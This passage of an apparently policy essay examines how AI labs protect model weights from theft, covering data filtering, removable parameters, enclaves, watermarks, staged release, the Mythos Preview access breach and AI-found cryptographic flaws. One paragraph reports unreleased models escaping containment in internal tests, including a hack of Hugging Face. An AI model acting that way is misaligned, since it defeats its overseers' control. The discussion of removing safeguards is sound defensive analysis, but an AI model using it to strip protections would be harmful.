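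O'Brien's team suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Much dangerous biology consists of such facts. A model can be very good at programming, law or history without knowing how anyone has altered a particular virus. Vaccine researchers need some of the same facts, but a lab can delete a lot of virology from the data without making its model worse for most customers.

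A lab can't filter hacking skill out of a coding model without also removing much of what makes the model worth selling. Finding a flaw in a program to exploit it is mostly the same work as finding it to repair it, and both depend on understanding code.

Proud and Fram's experiments suggest how difficult the separation would be. When they edited every layer to remove the model's Perl ability, three of five runs damaged its Bash ability too much before removing enough Perl. They then added Bash to the material the edit was supposed to protect, and all five new runs still damaged Bash first. Separating attack from defense could be harder than separating two languages, because an attacker and a defender may read the same code.

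Models also learn to hack by practising, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 apparently did in its trial-and-error training. Deleting documents would not have prevented that. A lab could leave attack exercises out of its training, but general programming practice might still teach much of the skill.

Filtering helps most with biology, where a lab may fear a rarer but worse disaster. It helps less with cyberattacks, which is a serious limitation because a stolen model's clearest advantage over open models in 2026 was in cyberattacks.

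### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text, and classifiers make mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its targets, only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. In a research programme run by Anthropic, they developed selective gradient masking, which trains the model on the unwanted text but confines what it learns from that text to a small part of the network, which the developer then deletes.

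The developer reserves a few parameters in each layer. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the developer switches off the reserved parameters, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any parameter. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, they also tend to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous text. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

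Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, compared with 13 million after RMU. The training data contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker had to teach the subject almost from scratch. Strict filtering was equally hard to reverse, but it left the model knowing less about medicine and chemistry. The masked model learned general subjects about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute.

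The researchers expect a masked model, like a filtered one, to be able to use dangerous text that a thief supplies. They measured how well their model predicted text, not whether it could do anything dangerous, and it was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to five billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, gives virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language a small module each. With half of the labels missing, a filtered model learned the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM with its modules switched off. However, they tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien's team used.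 The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, so the result is weak evidence about practical hacking skill.

GRAM lets a developer run one model for everybody and switch on a module only for customers it trusts. But a thief who copies the whole model gets the modules too and can switch them on. To protect against theft, a lab would have to delete the dangerous module or keep it on separate servers with tighter security. In a GRAM model with 800 million parameters, each module was only about 6% as large as the model, so an intruder who reached the separate servers could copy the module much faster than the full weights.

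*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. Here too, the removable part has to be somewhere the thief doesn't reach.

### Binding the weights to hardware

None of the safeguards so far stops the thief from running the model, but encryption can. Labs can easily encrypt weights in storage or while moving them between machines, but a chip normally needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. An intruder who controls the server can then read them from memory, as Brown and colleagues assume in their model of the race between copying and detection.

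Confidential computing, or encryption in use, tries to protect the weights while the model is running by decrypting them only inside a trusted enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read. To get the key, the chip first produces a signed report of the software it is running. A separate key server checks the report and sends the key only if the chip is genuine and the software is on an approved list. Someone who copies the weights from outside the enclave gets only the encrypted file. RAND recommended this approach for model weights in its 2024 study.

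An encrypted model is much less useful to a thief than a damaged one. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to little more than one bit per parameter, then repaired it with further training. It scored 54.9% on a general exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. When they gave the same training to a model filled with random numbers, it scored about 26%, roughly what guessing would achieve. A well-encrypted file looks like random numbers to anyone without the key, so further training wouldn't recover the model.

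The enclave protects the weights only if several other things are secure:

- The approved software must have no flaw that lets an intruder take it over. An intruder inside that software is inside the enclave too.
- The chip must keep its secrets from someone who can touch it. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves on commercial processors, for example by measuring tiny changes in timing or power use.
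- The manufacturer must protect the keys that make a chip's report believable. Someone who stole them could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave.
- The lab must control who can release keys or change the approved list. A dishonest employee with that power doesn't need to break any encryption.

A thief can also keep the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak. If it leaks a year later, the lab can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key, but the old key will still open the thief's copy. Open models may have caught up by then, so even a delay is valuable.

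Hardware support is incomplete as well. Brown's team note that some Nvidia chips can check at startup that they are running only authorised software, but not every server uses such features. In principle, a computer can also calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which would remove the need to trust the chip, but this is still far too slow for serving a frontier model.

Another approach is to build a lock into the model, so that it gives good answers only with a secret input or after a secret rearrangement of its weights. This assumes that the thief can't get the secret and can't train around the lock, and both assumptions are doubtful. The server needs the secret whenever it runs the model, so an intruder there may be able to take the secret along with the weights. A locked model may also keep enough of its structure for further training to repair it.

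Brown's team tested a similar safeguard that kept transforming parts of a network without changing its outputs, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker could undo much of this with standard algebra. In a test on one layer, tens of training steps were enough to make the layer useful again, although recovering the whole model looked much harder. This safeguard might slow a thief down, but a lab shouldn't rely on it as it would on encryption.

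### Marking each copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden signature in the weights that lets a lab recognise its own model. It can help the lab find out where the theft happened, but it doesn't stop a thief from using the model.

The version by Brown and colleagues hides 128 bits, enough to record when and where the lab made a copy, down to the data centre or server. It spreads these bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each only slightly, and adds spare bits so that the lab can correct errors when it reads the mark. Adding the mark takes about a tenth of a second per layer once the weights are loaded, so a lab could mark the copy on every server differently.

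Suppose a lab marks its copies this way and later finds its model for sale. If the mark traces the stolen copy to one server in March, investigators know which logs to read and which staff had access. They can close the route before someone uses it to steal the next model. The mark could also support legal action.

Fine-tuning barely damaged the mark. After training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the hidden bits had changed, and error correction recovered the full message. But O'Brien's team used about 250 times as much fine-tuning to attack their filtered models. Brown's team did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and apparently did not test whether it survives their own compression method, which they expect a thief to use to smuggle the weights out. A criminal who doesn't know about the mark might leave it in place, but a capable state would probably look for it.

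The lab also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark. That may happen if the thief sells or publishes them, but probably not if a state keeps them for itself.

### Criminal groups and states

A lab can attack its own model to learn what a thief would gain from stealing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI did this by fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful uses, and reported that they still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Labs should test closed models this way too, because the behaviour of a guarded service is weak evidence of what a stolen copy can do.

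Criminals and states differ mainly in what they can add to a stolen model. A gang may have no biologists, no collection of specialist papers and nobody who can fine-tune a large model, so a safeguard that can't be removed without all three could stop it. But if one skilled thief removes a safeguard from the weights and publishes the altered copy, every later user gets the model without it. A state can supply the missing expertise, and it may have stolen the model for research or espionage, which these safeguards don't restrict.

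The ratings below are judgements from small-scale experiments, since nobody has published a test of these methods on a stolen frontier model.

| Safeguard | Against a criminal group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Input filters, account checks and monitoring | No effect after theft | No effect after theft |
| Trained refusals | Stop only people who can't follow published methods | No real effect |
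| Tamper-resistant training | Adds some work, but simple attacks often succeed | Little effect |
| Unlearning | Hides knowledge from casual users; a little fine-tuning can restore it | Little effect |
| Filtering training data | A real obstacle in biology if the group lacks the missing text; little help against hacking | A modest cost, since a state can collect the text |
| Removable parameters | Similar to filtering, if the thief's copy lacks the dangerous part | Similar to filtering, though a state may steal that part too |
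| Encryption in use, with trusted enclaves | Strong, unless the group gets the key or an insider's help | Useful, but a state may attack the chips, the suppliers or the people who control the keys |
| Locks built into the model | May delay a group that has only the weights | Probably a short delay |
| Forensic watermark | Doesn't prevent use; may reveal the source if the copy turns up | Doesn't prevent use; the lab will probably never see the copy |

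## Does staged release limit the damage from a leak?

Few safeguards still work after a model's weights are stolen, so it matters who gets the model before then, and in what form. Staged release means giving a model to successively larger groups, with checks between the stages. It lets a lab reconsider wider release if an early stage goes badly, and it can give defenders time to use a model before attackers have a comparable one.

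Staged release works much better for hosted access than for weights, because a lab can widen or withdraw hosted access as it learns more but can't take back weights it has released.

### The value of being able to change course

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving wild land and developing it. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but can't get an ancient forest back after cutting it down. Arrow and Fisher showed that an owner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop than one who relies only on today's average estimate of costs and benefits. Preserving the land has extra value, which they called quasi-option value, because the owner can still act on the new information.

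Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Suppose a lab thinks its new model has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Publishing the weights would bring a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and do harm of 30 if it is dangerous. The average net benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so publishing looks worthwhile.

The lab could instead offer the model on its own servers for six months, find out whether it is dangerous, and publish the weights only if it isn't. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being harmless, the delay cuts the benefit of a harmless model from 10 to 9, and a dangerous model does no lasting harm before the lab withdraws it. The expected benefit of waiting is then 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

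But the weights might leak during those six months. If leaking a dangerous model does as much harm as publishing it, waiting is worth 7.2 − 6L, where L is the chance of a leak.

| Chance of a leak while the lab waits | Value of waiting | Value of publishing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 2 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 2 |

With these numbers, publishing at once is the better choice only if a leak is more than about 87% likely, so even a lab with mediocre security should wait. Waiting is worth only 1.2 if the lab learns nothing in six months and then publishes anyway.

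The argument's weak point is that waiting can also do permanent harm. If criminals break into a hospital through a flaw that the model could have helped it find first, that can't be undone either. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile, even with no risk of a leak, once the delay loses more than 7.5 of the 10 units of benefit. People who disagree about staged release often disagree about how much benefit the delay loses.

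### Stages that hand out weights

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

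OpenAI could not take back any of these versions, but it could have stopped before the next one. It did not control how long the delay would be useful. In August two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, holding back the original achieved little. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and offered access through its servers instead.

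When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but by mid-March volunteers were running the smallest version on laptops.

The French company Mistral shared a model with early-access customers, and in January 2024 an anonymous account posted it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the model as its own, but anyone could still download the leaked copy.

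Neither leak required hacking. If each recipient of the weights has an independent 1% chance of letting a copy out, the chance of a leak is 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. Careful vetting lowers that 1% chance, but one careless recipient can still give the model to everybody. Meta's scheme was therefore close to the bottom row of the table above, where the lab delays its release and gets almost no protection.

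Both models were weak by later standards, and nobody has tied a disaster to either. They are good evidence of how weights get out, but we can learn very little from them about how much harm a leaked frontier model would do.

### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model to the public because the model was so good at attacking software. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the company as expecting such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to deploying them safely. Glasswing was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before that happened.

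The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. All the partners used the model remotely, and none needed a copy of the weights.

A company that picks the defenders will leave some out. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reported that CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access two weeks after the model's launch, although the NSA was already using it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic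 also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the about 200 included by then.

The US government tested Anthropic's Mythos model on its own networks. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, citing the head of the NSA. An official later confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The government is much better off learning about these vulnerabilities from its own test than from an intruder with a stolen copy of the model.

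### How fast the repairs went

After six weeks, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of that severity. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

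Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The figures from this scan are more informative because they cover the flaws from discovery to repair.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview as high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
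| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic reported without a full check, because maintainers had asked for them directly.)

Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches, though Anthropic may have missed some repairs that maintainers made quietly. It expected many more patches soon, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average.

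Anthropic estimated that, after excluding false alarms, its scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Maintainers would have to fix 75 flaws a week to repair them all in 12 months, or 150 a week to do so in six. By 22 May, they had fixed 75 in total. The head start was probably closer to six months than 12, since Anthropic's researchers judged in September that models with similar abilities had arrived.

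A more powerful model would not have helped much with repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. They were faster largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic did not give the severity of those flaws, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a lab should devote part of a head start to people who can make repairs.

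### Two weeks with an uninvited group

The forum members who accessed Mythos Preview on launch day apparently got in through an outside vendor's systems. The group told Bloomberg it had been using the model to build simple websites, according to Tech Brew. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

This was an access breach, which Anthropic could end. The group still had access on 23 April, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If Anthropic closed the route soon afterwards, the group had the model for about two and a half weeks. Someone who had copied the weights on 7 April would have had about five months before an open model with similar abilities appeared, and could have kept using the copy after that. On these estimates, keeping the weights on a server would have cut the time the group had the model before an open equivalent appeared by about nine-tenths.

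The actual reduction in damage was probably smaller, because a hostile group could have spent the two and a half weeks asking the model for new attacks every night. It could have kept those attacks after Anthropic closed its access, and each would have worked until the software's maker fixed the flaw and users installed the fix. Unauthorized access is most dangerous in the first weeks because few fixes exist yet, and in April there were hardly any.

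Anthropic also seems to have been slow to notice. It told Bloomberg it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests it heard about the group from outside. Requests for simple websites would hardly stand out to a system that looks for cyberattacks. A group that asked for attacks would have stood out more, unless it broke the work into innocent-looking pieces.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen". Thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, and each new partner made a breach more likely. Lindner also inferred that if people from a random online forum had got in, China already had too. That doesn't follow, but it is a sensible assumption for planning, because the group needed only a contractor's access and a good guess, and a competent intelligence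 service could manage both.

In June, Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said the White House had imposed the limits partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Separately, James (2026), in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, identified SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, as the phone company at the centre of the controversy. It had joined Glasswing in early June and lost its access days before the US order of 12 June. One anonymous source is thin evidence that a Chinese group used the model at all, but if one did, this was another access breach.

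### When access disappears

The June order also showed how reversible access can hurt the people who rely on it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, but some organisations kept the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) named Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos among them. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The export rule determined who kept the model, largely regardless of who was doing the most useful defensive work.

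More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. According to the Associated Press, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so the order took a tool from American defenders while adversaries could still use others. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) made a similar point about the bypass that had worried the government. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the bypass found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass.

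If the experts were right that other models were nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, and Glasswing's restrictions did less than Anthropic hoped. But in that case the defenders can't have lost much either, since they could have used the same alternatives. The experts' letter makes a stronger case for a narrower claim, that a defender who has built its routine around one hosted model needs notice before losing it. Repairs can take several months, and a company or government can end access in an afternoon. A lab could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which defenders would keep access during a general shutdown, though it could not promise to disobey an order.

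### How labs divide up access

Anthropic now runs several stages at once. Fable 5, which it released widely in June, is a limited version of Mythos with safeguards that block much cyber work. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass those safeguards, and it suspects that no developer can currently make them perfect. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions.

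OpenAI introduced a restricted model of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the summer the government asked OpenAI to limit its next general model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so the stages of a release are partly a government decision. An executive order in early June also set up a voluntary scheme that lets federal experts examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release.

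Google was a Glasswing partner, but software maintainers can benefit from its own tool, CodeMender, without having access to it. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, is an AI agent that finds flaws and writes patches. Google's researchers reviewed each patch before sending it to the software's maintainers, and had contributed 72 by the time of the announcement.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What they get | What a careless or dishonest participant could let out |
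|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Remote use of the model for defensive work | A login, and any attacks the model has written |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | The public | Remote use of a limited version | Ways round the safeguards |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security professionals | Remote use with fewer safeguards | A login, and any attacks the model has written |
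| OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | A restricted group | Use of a model for security work | A login, and any attacks the model has written |
| Google, CodeMender | Maintainers of open-source software | Repairs that Google's staff have checked | Details of a flaw before users have installed the repair |

None of these schemes repeats Meta's and Mistral's mistake of giving participants the weights. Google's approach exposes the least, but the lab's staff have to check every repair to software they know less well than its maintainers do. Remote access lets thousands of engineers work on code they know, but it also creates thousands of logins that someone could misuse. Glasswing's main problem in May was a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, which is a reason to accept that risk.

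### Keeping the strongest models internal

By late 2026 some people at the leading labs wanted to stop at the first stage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for the labs' own use, though outsiders might still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Others wanted to stop training new models.

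Internal use has security advantages. Customers can't misuse the model because they can't reach it, and competitors can't distill it by collecting its answers. The lab can also set a much tighter limit on outgoing data.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to resist a ban on releases, but the facts support its claim. According to Mills, unreleased models had been difficult to contain in internal tests and were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. A model that runs on the lab's own systems, with access to its code, may have more opportunity to do damage there than in a customer's chat window. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of one recent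 model to do more security work, a precaution that a rule about releases would not require.

Someone can still steal a model that the lab keeps internal, and the theft does more harm if nobody outside the lab has prepared. In the earlier example, a spy who copied a model two months after training ended had seven months before open models caught up. If the lab had never released the model, competitors could not have trained on its answers and might have needed, say, three months longer, giving the spy ten months. Outside defenders would have spent that time fixing the flaws that weaker models could find, perhaps without knowing that a stronger one existed.

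If nobody steals the model, keeping it internal for three months helps by delaying the spread of dangerous abilities. Keeping a model internal is therefore a bet that the lab can prevent theft, and its managers are badly placed to judge the odds because skilled spies leave little evidence.

For a leak, the most important stage of release is the one in which a lab keeps a model from the public but lets selected defenders use it remotely. This stage can begin as soon as the model can find flaws that older models miss. Remote access makes an access breach more likely, as it did on Glasswing's first day, but it adds no copies of the weights and lets defenders start repairs before anyone has to discover a theft.

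The case for sharing early is strongest for cyberattacks, because the skill that finds a flaw also helps repair it, and a repair can take as little as two weeks. The case is weaker for biology. A model that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous does not give hospitals a ready defense against it, and new vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to produce. A lab with such a model has less to gain from sharing it widely with defenders, and more reason to restrict the model's dangerous knowledge to a very small group.

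## How can outside defenders prepare before a leak is confirmed?

Stolen knowledge does harm when someone uses it against a vulnerable target, such as an unpatched server, a message in weak encryption, or a company that will make any DNA a customer orders. Nobody can recall the knowledge, but people can often patch the server, change the encryption or get the company to check its orders. These repairs work equally well against a thief, a rival who discovers the same thing independently, or a criminal who downloads an open-weight model a few months later. They are worth making even if nobody has stolen anything, so defenders don't have to wait for a lab to find out whether it has been robbed.

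### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for this approach in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first model with a new ability is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. A government that wants to stop the ability from spreading has to control more people each year as the equipment they need gets cheaper, and its controls become more intrusive. Toner preferred to prepare society during what the essay calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

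*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what preparation might involve. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Its measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For example, if a model can break into hospital computers, the police can deter attackers, and the hospital can patch its systems and keep backups to restore patients' records afterwards.

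Defenders are ready in time if the delay before they start, plus the time the work takes, is shorter than the buffer. In 2026 that buffer was roughly four to eight months, the time open-weight models took to match closed ones. A two-month repair that starts a month late fits within it, but a three-year replacement programme does not, even if it starts on the first day. Defenders have to start the longer programme based on a forecast, before any model has the ability. A theft also ends the buffer early for the thief.

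A serious weakness of Toner's approach is that some harms, especially biological ones, have no quick fix. If useful preparations take years and the buffer lasts months, most of the benefit has to come from preparations already under way or from keeping the capability scarce for longer. The buffer also helps only if people use it, and they often don't, even when the fix is free.

### The hacking tools stolen from the NSA

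In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. The most damaging, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It let an attacker run a program on another machine over the network without anyone clicking on anything. *The Washington Post* later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

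| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, uses it | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, uses it | 105 |

The month's warning meant that any supported computer that installed updates automatically was safe from EternalBlue before the public could download it. Criminals then took only 28 days to turn the published tool into WannaCry. If Microsoft had first learned of the flaw on the day of the leak and had needed more than four weeks to write and test a patch, WannaCry would have arrived before any Windows computer was patched.

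WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's central IT body had sent alerts about the patch in March and April. Some organisations had not acted on them, and others ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and offered a free patch for it only after the attack began. Some hospital scanners and other equipment also depend on old software, which hospital staff may not be allowed to update themselves.

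Secrecy probably caused some delay too. Microsoft rated the March patch critical, as it rates many others, but did not say that thieves already had a working attack. A hospital administrator choosing which updates to test first could not tell that this one mattered more than the rest.

NotPetya got into many companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It used EternalBlue, but it also stole passwords from each infected computer's memory and used them to log in to others, including ones patched against EternalBlue. One unpatched machine could therefore endanger a whole network. If each of an office's 100 computers has a 99% chance of being patched, there is a 63% chance that at least one isn't. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

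The thieves who published the tools may not have been the first outsiders to have them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had used a version of one of the NSA's tools since March 2016, more than a year before the April leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied it after seeing the NSA use it in an attack. If so, the NSA lost control of the tool by using it, and better security on its own servers would not have prevented that. The patch was the only defense that worked however an attacker had obtained the tool.

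### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. In a common version, each computer picks a private number and sends the other a public number calculated from it. That calculation is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the private number from the public one, or proved that no such method exists. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might find such a method.

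On 2 December the NSA told the owners of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. Those computers could in theory break today's methods but are not yet powerful enough. The notice, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, gave as a second reason that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. In a joint statement with two other US agencies that day, the NSA said that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Eight technology companies backed the faster move, according to Ma (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

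Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had been testing unreleased models when they separately found mathematical flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. According to the joint statement, these flaws had always existed, left the post-quantum standards unaffected and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

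Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, supported the main claim. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected standards or said whether the findings weakened them slightly or broke them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

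An attack can break encryption in theory and still be too slow to use. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common choice for public-key cryptography, takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. A machine that did 10^18 steps a second would need about ten trillion years to finish. If someone found an attack that took 2^100 steps, cryptographers might well call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, which suggests that the finding does not yet make an attack possible in as little as two weeks.

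### What secrecy buys, and for whom

Withholding the method gives defenders time, but it helps the fast ones most. If the attack is practical for anyone who knows it, and an adversary would need eight months to rediscover it, a company that can replace its encryption in six months escapes harm as long as the labs keep the method secret. If they publish it, the company is exposed for all six months. A government department that needs four years is exposed for 48 months if the labs publish and 40 if they don't. Secrecy still helps the department, but it doesn't remove the need to replace its encryption faster.

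A public warning also reveals useful information, because researchers work harder on a problem once they know it has a solution. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance told people to remove. As quoted by Tsai, he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA, the other common method, might be all right for a while. That inference could easily be wrong. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA had not said in the guidance that the algorithms had weakened, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. Separately, the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Foreign intelligence agencies could read all of this too.

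The people who have to do the upgrading benefited less. The civilian standards agency, NIST, issued a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complained that the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy and that everyone else had only hints. Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, feared a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. The trade press was also confused. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's notice to papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier about a theoretical attack on the *post-quantum* methods. The labs later said that the notice and the papers were unrelated. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

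It seems reasonable to withhold the method while defenders migrate. Refusing to name the affected algorithms is harder to justify, since a bank with a thousand systems needs to know which to replace first, and attackers can already make a good guess. But the people making that decision know something their critics don't, which is how much the names would reveal.

### The request to stop looking

The US government also asked the labs to pause AI-powered cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI didn't announce a pause, but the companies said they were adding safeguards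 to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. The NSA was also considering rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first.

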